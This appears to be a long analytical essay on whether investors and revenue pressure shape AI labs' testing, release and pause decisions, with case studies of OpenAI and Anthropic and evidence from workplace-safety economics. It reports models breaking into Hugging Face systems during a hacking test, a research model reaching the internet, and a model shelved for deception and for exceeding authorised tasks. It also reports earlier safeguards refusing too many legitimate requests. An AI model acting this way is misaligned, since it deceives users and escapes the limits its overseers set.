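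Microsoft got only some of what it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was too risky, but Summers joined the board anyway. Nadella also testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. One of the people Microsoft suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, became a director in March 2024.

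The new board had less expertise in AI safety than the old one, probably in part because of Microsoft's commercial preferences. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, which soon disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control extremely powerful AI. The failed dismissal may have weakened the people who would have defended the team, but there is no evidence that an investor asked OpenAI to close it.

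### Everyday pressure in the trial record

These text messages and testimony became public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in April 2026. Its most useful evidence on investors concerns the years before Altman's dismissal.

According to notes Murati wrote in 2022, the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most was reaching $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott required this to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. This is the clearest documented case of return pressure at a frontier lab, because Microsoft's stated reason was entirely commercial.

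OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. GeekWire's account of the filings includes no document that connects the launch to the revenue target. Altman described ChatGPT as a research preview based on existing technology, and it was free at first.

Nadella also asked, in mid-January 2023, when OpenAI would start selling ChatGPT subscriptions. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month, but said the date was flexible and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that "sooner is best". The request made little or no difference to the date, since OpenAI launched the subscription on 1 February, about when Altman had already planned to. The only delay Altman mentioned was over legal issues. The decision was also about when to charge for a product that millions of people already used, not whether to cut short the tests on a new model.

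Altman's deference to Microsoft may be more revealing than Nadella's answer, because an investor has little need to press a lab whose chief executive already wants to make it money. In 2021, while negotiating an earlier investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

Musk's lawyers selected many of these exhibits to support his case, so they would leave out any meetings at which Microsoft urged patience. The jury did not settle the matter, because it found in May that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

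### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's investors faced a different kind of dispute in early 2026, over what customers could do with Claude. In July 2025 the company had signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

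On Friday 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors from using it as a supplier. The same day, OpenAI agreed to provide AI for classified work under a contract that Altman said contained the same two limits.

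Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* described the investors' response, based on accounts from seven people who knew about the talks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the dispute with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Investors told Anthropic they supported it but wanted a settlement. Some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonised officials when he should have cultivated them.

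The investors made these calls to protect the business, as any investor who wanted a return might have done. Hegseth had said that every government contractor would have to stop using Claude in all its work, not just its military work. Anthropic disputed that he had the power to require this, but it sold mainly to businesses and was approaching an IPO, so even an uncertain threat was alarming.

Investors disagreed about which course would make more money, so return pressure pushed Amodei in both directions. An investor who wanted a return might equally have told him to stand firm. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store during the dispute, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to $19 billion within a few weeks. Some investors who spoke to Reuters thought Amodei could no longer give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his position.

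In *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026), six Anthropic investors described their views, some of which had little to do with returns. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's two limits but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same military uses with far fewer constraints. He did not expect the dispute to do the company much harm, so he must have objected for some reason other than its share value. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap simply disagreed with Anthropic's position.

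Patrick Hable, who runs 3 Comma Capital, took the opposite side. He expected the dispute to be good for Anthropic overall, but said Amodei had done the right thing "even if that would be a net negative". This is close to investor ideology in favour of restraint. But because Hable expected a gain, it was easy for him to say he would accept a loss. He was also one of about 270 investors, most of whom have far less influence than Amazon.

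Anthropic's large investors said almost nothing in public. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy declined to take the company's side when Anthropic came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Amazon also has its own government business to protect. But the investors' silence does not prove disapproval, since one said Anthropic had asked them not to comment, and another feared making things worse.

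Anthropic kept both limits and went to court. Amodei told investors he would keep looking for a solution, so they may have influenced his tone, but he did not make the concession the Pentagon wanted. He refused before the IPO gave Anthropic's founders their voting majority, while venture investors still had their own director, so formal founder control can't be the whole reason investor pressure failed. Anthropic's popularity with other investors probably helped him resist, since the company had just raised $30 billion.

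The government imposed the designation under two separate legal powers, and the courts have split over it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The 2–1 ruling supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, which is narrower than what Hegseth had first described. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal, Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

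The collapse in sales that the most anxious investors feared did not happen. By the third quarter Anthropic was earning revenue at more than three times the March rate, and the IPO went ahead. The company might have earned still more without the dispute, but if Amodei had followed those investors' advice, he would have given up a principle without needing to do so to prevent a collapse.

This episode provides little evidence about whether investors hurry labs. It concerned permitted uses of a model that Anthropic had already released, and nobody is reported to have asked for shorter tests or a smaller safety budget. None of the named investors made the accelerationist argument that slower AI development causes deaths.

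### Investors who disagree with a company they own

Joe Lonsdale, the founder of 8VC, owns part of Anthropic and opposes its campaign for AI regulation. At a conference in September 2026, he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing for "very dangerous" because it could let a few companies control government policy. He was referring to efforts by people close to the two labs to fund groups that want stricter rules. He also said there that he was proud of his investment and that it was hard to second-guess such a successful company, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

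If Lonsdale is right that regulation would entrench the leading labs, it would also make his Anthropic shares more valuable. He is therefore arguing against his interest as an Anthropic shareholder, which makes his sincerity more plausible. But he also invests in many younger technology companies through 8VC, and an AI oligopoly could charge them more or shut them out, so he might gain overall if Anthropic's campaign failed.

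Either way, he complained about Anthropic's politics, not about how long it tests Claude. There is no sign that he asked Anthropic to change its release policy or threatened to sell. An investor can apparently think a lab's public position is dangerous and still leave its management alone, at least while the investment is doing well.

Other investors who disagree with a lab don't invest in it. According to press reports, 1789 Capital, a venture firm whose partners include Donald Trump Jr., declined to invest in Anthropic on ideological grounds. If the reports are right, the firm put its beliefs ahead of a promising investment. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to at least $1.3 trillion at the IPO, so anyone who refused to buy at the February price missed a large gain.

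The refusal had no obvious effect on Anthropic, which had more than enough willing investors. But it creates a selection effect in statistics on shareholders, because critics who refuse to invest never appear among them. The accelerationists who remain may be the ones, like Lonsdale, who can tolerate Anthropic's caution. A researcher who found that accelerationist shareholders had no effect on Anthropic might have studied only those least inclined to interfere.

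In 2024 the Ford Foundation, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, and Omidyar Network, the investment arm of eBay's founder and his wife, spent a combined $7.5 million on just under 250,000 Anthropic shares. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reported that the three charitable investors wanted to support the company's mission as well as earn a return. Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network had offered Anthropic a shareholder "invested in the mission components".

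The three investors gained no formal say at Anthropic. They had no side agreements with the company and hoped only for regular conversations. "We're under no illusions," Kubzansky said of their influence. Their main request was that companies using AI consult their workers about it, which did not concern release dates.

The foundations had even less leverage than the size of their investment suggests, because they bought their shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Anthropic received none of the money, so it had no reason to fear losing it. The foundations planned to sell if Anthropic betrayed its values, but another buyer would then take their place. Leaders of other foundations had wanted to join but could not get approval before the auction deadlines. A couple of foundations pulled out because their teams doubted the investment would do any good and asked why such a rich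 company needed their money.

The foundations also chose a lab that already behaved as they wished. Roy Swan of the Ford Foundation praised Anthropic's people for putting safety ahead of getting to market quickly. A future dataset might show that a cautious lab had mission-minded shareholders, and researchers could easily credit those shareholders for caution that predated their investment.

### Why the public cases may mislead

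Most pressure on a lab never becomes public. Outsiders learned about Microsoft's 2022 revenue target and Nadella's message about subscriptions only because Musk sued. A shareholder lawsuit similarly uncovered Andreessen's texts to Zuckerberg. No comparable lawsuit has made public the messages between Mistral or Safe Superintelligence and their investors. Even a court can recover only what people wrote down. During the search for new OpenAI directors, Nadella texted to ask for Summers's phone number, but the thread does not record what they said to each other.

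The people who do talk have reasons to shape the story. Investors who told reporters in November 2023 that they might sue OpenAI's directors were also putting pressure on those directors. Nadella gave his account while Musk was suing Microsoft for billions of dollars, so he had good reason to play down the company's influence over the nonprofit. Khosla's article argued that good founders do far more good than bad ones do harm, a view that can help a venture capitalist appeal to founders who are choosing an investor. A few weeks after the OpenAI crisis, Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* argued that venture capitalists' public views on AI are partly marketing, and that their financial incentives are more alike than their arguments.

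The effect of investors' beliefs is also hard to see in a crisis. When a board dismisses a chief executive and the staff threaten to leave, investors may lose everything, so they all press for the same outcome whatever they think about AI. A decision to test a model for another three weeks puts far less money at risk. An investor's beliefs could more easily tip that decision, but the press would be unlikely to hear about it. None of the investors in these episodes is known to have asked a lab to release a model early when waiting would have been more profitable.

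## Release and delay decisions as money pressure grew

Following one lab over several years avoids some of the problems of comparing different labs. Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from five days in 2023, and Khosla Ventures has owned part of it for about as long. OpenAI's valuation, however, grew almost thirtyfold between April 2023 and March 2026. A constant can't easily explain a change, so if OpenAI's safety tests got shorter as its valuation rose, return pressure is a more likely cause than Vinod Khosla's beliefs.

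Money pressure is only a possible explanation, because much else changed at OpenAI. Most of the old board and many senior researchers left, the models became far more capable, and competitors caught up. An investor's influence can also grow or shrink while the investor's beliefs stay the same.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Financial Times later reported that testers had six months to examine it before release. One tester said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

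OpenAI moved faster on its next major release, GPT-4o. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had fixed a May launch date, and that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet it. Staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before the conference opened.

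In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside testers days for tests that had once taken months. Some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. People who knew about the tests blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI, and one said OpenAI wanted to release models faster because demand for them had grown. OpenAI said it could test more quickly because it had automated many of its tests.

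Testing time fell as OpenAI's valuation rose from about $29 billion when it released GPT-4 to $86 billion around the time of GPT-4o and $300 billion when it released o3. But these are only three releases, and the testing figures don't all measure the same thing. The six months for GPT-4 covered the whole period before release, while the week for GPT-4o covered one set of tests. OpenAI's reply about automation is also partly convincing. A computer can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight, but it can't so easily replace a person who spends two months looking for abilities that nobody thought to ask about. The decline also didn't continue, since some outside testers had two to three weeks with GPT-5.5 in 2026.

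OpenAI also fell short of a promise to invest in safety. In July 2023 it announced its Superalignment team and promised the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people who knew about the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20%. OpenAI could have meant to provide most of the computing power later in the four years, but it closed the team after ten months, so we can't know.

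Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint fits the return-pressure explanation well, because OpenAI could also use those chips to run ChatGPT for paying customers.

The insiders in these reports blamed launch dates, competitors, demand and the priority given to products. In the newspapers' accounts, none of them blamed an investor's beliefs or mentioned an investor asking for shorter tests. Khosla Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz both owned OpenAI shares by then, but executives who wanted to upstage Google would have had a reason to hurry no matter who the shareholders were.

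### Anthropic before its listing

Dario Amodei has described the same pressure more openly than most chief executives. In February 2026, shortly after Anthropic's $30 billion funding round, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quoted him as saying, "We're trying to keep this 10x revenue curve going." Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold in each of the previous three years. Amodei was describing the need to survive as a business, and he didn't mention investors who thought slowing AI was wrong.

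Later that month Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which precautions its models require. The original 2023 policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that promise and instead said it would delay development if it both considered itself the leader of the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody.

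Kaplan's argument is reasonable if the competitors are less careful, but it is also convenient for a company that needs its revenue to grow tenfold. The timing fits return pressure and competition equally well. The two are hard to separate because losing to a competitor is the main way a delay would cost Anthropic money.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made announcements that seemed to reverse their reputations. Anthropic, which was preparing to publish its prospectus, introduced new versions of its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models. Their safeguards would interrupt users 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Customers had complained that the earlier versions refused too many legitimate requests. OpenAI, whose listing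 was further off, warned that the safeguards on its new GPT-6 Astra model might stop legitimate work, and limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

We can't tell from Anthropic's percentages whether the new models were less safe. Suppose a filter used to interrupt 100 of every 1,000 medical questions, and 5 of those 100 were dangerous. After an 85% cut, it interrupts 15. Customers and shareholders would welcome the cut however Anthropic achieved it, but a filter that had become better at recognising danger could still catch all 5, while one that had simply become less sensitive would probably catch 1 or none.

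By late September, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Moving that many people off its products suggests the company was not cutting caution in every area before a listing.

### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI slowed down several times in the second half of 2026. In July, during an internal test of their hacking ability, some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra, then unreleased, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

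On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was slowing down further because of the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra. It had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the newest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned run remained on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

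The August pause had little visible effect on OpenAI's next model. Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, 刘 (2026) reported in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was the first to meet its "critical" threshold for hacking and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, five weeks after saying it would slow down.

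The new safeguards required extra computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself. This is one of the few public figures for safety investment at a frontier lab, and unlike the Superalignment promise, it describes work OpenAI was already doing.

OpenAI chose a financially difficult time to slow down and spend more on safety, which suggests that return pressure does not always lead to haste. Its revenue grew 18% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. 刘 noted that reports of OpenAI shareholders' disappointment with this growth came out just as the company announced the pause in August.

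OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It paused training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and its other public products kept running, 北京商报 reported, so the pause delayed research but did not immediately reduce sales. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any large reinforcement-learning run before continuing it.

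That same day Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 bears most directly on release timing, because OpenAI had planned to start selling the model within weeks. Releasing it might have revived the company's stalled sales growth. But it might also have reduced sales overall, because businesses don't want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Someone who cared only about profit could therefore have supported the cancellation too.

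### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic needed at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

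*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. They included several of the most senior leaders of teams that improve the models' abilities, according to *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026). Reassigning a team leader is a greater sacrifice for a company than announcing a delay, and is harder to fake.

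Anthropic hadn't yet started training this model, though some coverage treated the training delay as a delayed release. The later start will probably delay the release too, but perhaps by less than six weeks if Anthropic uses the time to prepare. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new advanced models. That pause directly affects release timing because it can keep a finished model from customers.

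Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a much longer halt, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they thought this figure was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is roughly one day for every two or three weeks Anthropic waits, because its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime.

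Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland and his colleagues expect that keeping this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. So the wait, though the less prominent of the two measures, may slow AI down much more than the other.

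The amount of money Anthropic gave up is more useful for judging investors' influence, but nobody outside the company can calculate it. If its research loses only a few days, its commercial position may not suffer much either. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or part of its commercial lead "at many points" in its history. That may well be true, but he is a founder who has just sold the public $81 billion of stock on the strength of a reputation for responsibility, so he isn't impartial.

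The timing after the listing is suggestive but hard to interpret. A company with that much new cash can wait more easily than one about to raise it. But Anthropic had planned to start training in November, so it may have chosen to delay before its shares began trading. Amodei said only that the company had decided "recently".

### Does more money mean less caution?

The most valuable labs were not consistently the least cautious in late 2026, which suggests that rising valuations did not simply make labs less careful.

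| Date | Lab and decision | Money at the time | Reason given by the lab or insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI tests GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week | $86 billion valuation | A fixed launch date, just before Google's conference |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gives some testers of o3 less than a week | $300 billion valuation | Competition and demand; automated tests |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to stop training if precautions aren't ready | $380 billion valuation | Competitors would continue |
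| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Revenue growth disappoints shareholders | The Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability |
| September 2026 | Anthropic cuts safeguard interruptions | Preparing its prospectus | Too many refusals of legitimate requests |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Preparing for a later listing | A model reached the internet; failed alignment tests |
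| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training by at least six weeks | Has just raised $81 billion | A higher standard of safety |

The decisions up to February 2026 fit the simple story, but most of the later ones don't. This doesn't prove that the labs became more careful relative to the danger, because a lab can take more precautions than before and still run a bigger risk if its models are more dangerous. GPT-4 could not have broken into Hugging Face, so a lab that tested a 2026 model for as long as it tested GPT-4 would be taking more risk than it took in 2023.

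How badly a lab needs cash, as distinct from how much it is worth, doesn't predict much about its release and delay decisions, because the two labs behaved in opposite ways. Anthropic relaxed its safeguards shortly before it sold shares and announced a delay soon after the sale, as we would expect if the need for money discouraged caution. OpenAI stopped training and cancelled a release in September, while it was seeking new money.

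Competition explains the older decisions well. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. But competitors were at least as close in the autumn of 2026, when the two leading labs slowed down anyway. One possible reason is that each had begun to expect restraint from the others. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). However, public agreement is easy to give, and OpenAI's August pause came before it.

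Incidents and stronger models best explain OpenAI's behaviour. Its August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in by a few weeks, its September pause began on the day a model reached the internet, and the company changed the same systems that had failed. They explain Anthropic's decision less well, since Amodei denied that an incident had prompted it, but Anthropic's models were also improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that the company was developing them about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

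The labs also had reason to expect regulation. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that the August pause came as Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, pointed out that by late November the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions were growing. In the essay revealing the delay, Amodei proposed a law that would require testing, outside evaluators and waiting periods, and presented Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following it. A lab that expects such a law loses little by obeying early and may gain some say over what it requires.

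Labs have financial as well as ethical reasons to protect their reputations. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online before OpenAI's leaders discussed a joint pause with competitors in September. Anthropic faced more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, Nolan reported, and a coalition of safety advocates had just declared that it wasn't a safe lab. Amodei says many recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices. If he is right, losing that reputation would make it harder to hire the people who build its products, which should concern even a purely financial investor.

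Labs may also have less flattering reasons to pause. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan. Pausing a training run can free chips for customers, which offsets some of the cost of caution. Some sceptics quoted by 刘 suspected that labs would use safety pauses to excuse training runs that had gone badly. Readers commenting on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) raised a similar doubt about Anthropic, and one asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. Outsiders can't rule this out, but such a lie seems unlikely because more than 100 employees who were changing jobs could expose it.

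Accelerationist belief explains little of this sequence. OpenAI's accelerationist shareholders held their stakes when it shortened its tests and when it cancelled a model, so their beliefs alone can't explain both decisions. Their influence might have fallen as bigger investors diluted their stakes. If so, they could still have contributed to the earlier decision to shorten tests, but nothing in the reports from 2024 and 2025 suggests they did.

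### What the share price showed

Anthropic's listing created a new kind of evidence, because a share price shows within minutes whether investors like an announcement. On 30 November the shares opened about 7% higher and closed at $106.45, up 15.9%. Investors seemed to welcome the company's announcement that it would slow down, even though they had bought into one of the fastest-growing companies in history.

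Economists use a method called an event study to check such impressions. It compares a share's movement with the movement that would probably have happened without the news:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

Researchers usually estimate the expected return from several months of earlier trading. They assume it equals α + β × the market's return, where α is the share's usual daily drift and β measures how strongly it follows the market. If α is 0 and β is 1.5, a 2% rise in the market implies a 3% rise in the share. If the share rises 5% that day, its abnormal return is 2%.

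Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November, while the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Anthropic's abnormal return was 15.86 − 1.45 = 14.4% if its shares normally moved in line with the index, or 13.0% if they normally moved twice as much. But technology companies with large AI businesses did better than the index that day. Alphabet rose 7.4%, and using that as the expected return reduces Anthropic's abnormal return to 8.5%. This comparison is imperfect because Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and so profits when Anthropic's shares rise.

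Nobody can choose properly between these figures, because Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days. That gives five daily returns, far too few to estimate α and β. The returns also varied widely. The shares fell about 8% on 20 November and rose 11% on 27 November, the last trading day before the announcement. Researchers usually want an abnormal return to be about twice a share's normal daily swing before they rule out chance. If Anthropic's normal swing is around 10%, even a 14.4% abnormal return is too small to rule it out.

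The shares may have been recovering anyway. They had dropped as low as $73.85 the week before, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), well under the public offering price of $83. On the Korean news site iNews24, 정 (2026) suggested in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that bargain hunters could explain part of the rise.

A more serious problem is that investors had other news to react to. Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough against encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. Reuters then reported that the company had found a weakness in a type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Cloudflare's shares rose 11.9% that day, and those of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, rose 10.1%. Investors were evidently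 trading on the encryption story, and some may have bought Anthropic because they thought it had an astonishing new model rather than because it had been cautious.

Investors learned about the training delay, the staff moves, the waiting period and Amodei's proposals for regulation all at once, from his essay. They may have liked the prospect of a law that slowed Anthropic's competitors as well. They may also have reasoned that only a company with a comfortable lead would volunteer to wait. In that case, the delay raised the price by revealing Anthropic's strength, even though the waiting itself might still have cost money.

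The timing of the rise within the day doesn't help much in judging whether the essay caused it. The essay was public shortly before trading opened, so investors could have priced it in at once, yet more than half of the day's rise came after the opening. They may have needed time to read its 4,000 words, or they may have been responding to something else.

If the result did hold up, and investors valued Anthropic more highly because it waited, ordinary shareholders would have wanted the delay too, and it would no longer look like a sacrifice by founders whom shareholders can't outvote. Return pressure would then have favoured caution, at least for a lab in Anthropic's position. In that case we would expect committed accelerationists to oppose the delay and profit-seekers to support it. None of the coverage of the announcement named a shareholder who objected.

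## Studies of owners and safety in other industries

Nobody has run a controlled study of how investors affect AI labs. Economists have had better data in other industries, including official records of injuries and deaths at thousands of factories, mines and nursing homes, and changes of owner or income that they could compare with the years before. Their results give a sense of how large such effects are when researchers can measure them, and of what makes them larger or smaller, but they can't show what happened inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

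### Earnings targets and money shortages

Listed American companies report their earnings every three months, and investors compare them with analysts' forecasts. Even a narrow miss can sharply lower a company's share price. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the accounting professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel give the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the forecast.

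*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined companies that exactly met or just beat their earnings forecasts. Managers at these companies probably strained to reach the forecast, while those who beat it easily had no need to strain and those who missed it badly had little hope of reaching it. The sample covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 yearly injury records from their workplaces, according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017).

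OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that just met their earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, a difference of roughly 12%. Busy periods, which can raise both earnings and accidents, don't seem to explain the difference, because the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably did not have the most injuries. Injuries at the companies that just met their forecasts were associated with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and with higher output per worker.

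*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021), however, reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow. Analysts question managers on earnings calls, and managers discussed safety more often on calls with more analysts listening. So analysts' scrutiny may protect workers even if their forecasts put workers at risk.

A shortage of money can also harm safety. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by 22 cents per dollar of assets (one standard deviation in their data), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year.

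A link between debt and injuries is weak evidence by itself, since a badly run company may both borrow too much and hurt its workers. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, a new law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave companies with such profits more cash. In 2008, companies whose loans happened to fall due struggled to refinance them. When oil prices rose, companies that owned both oil wells and unrelated factories had more money to spend on the factories.

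Injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less, especially at companies with a lot of debt. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test included only 19 oil producers, so it wouldn't be convincing alone, but it is hard to think of one hidden factor that would explain the same pattern in all three tests.

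Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value was 6.1% lower for each standard-deviation rise in its injury rate. If injuries caused the lower value, the companies that skimped on safety were losing money for their shareholders. They may have skimped anyway because training costs money now, and its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure.

A lab that is short of cash might likewise release a model earlier than is in its own interest because it needs revenue that quarter. A researcher who found such a release would have to rule out a cash shortage before attributing the timing to anyone's beliefs.

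*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke a condition of a loan, which lets the lender intervene in how the company is run. The paper attributes this to lenders' pressure to cut costs. A lender mostly wants its money back, so this is close to a pure case of return pressure combined with control rights.

### Two kinds of private equity buyout

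Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit some years later. They have full control and strong financial incentives. If return pressure always harmed safety, safety should clearly get worse after these firms buy a company.

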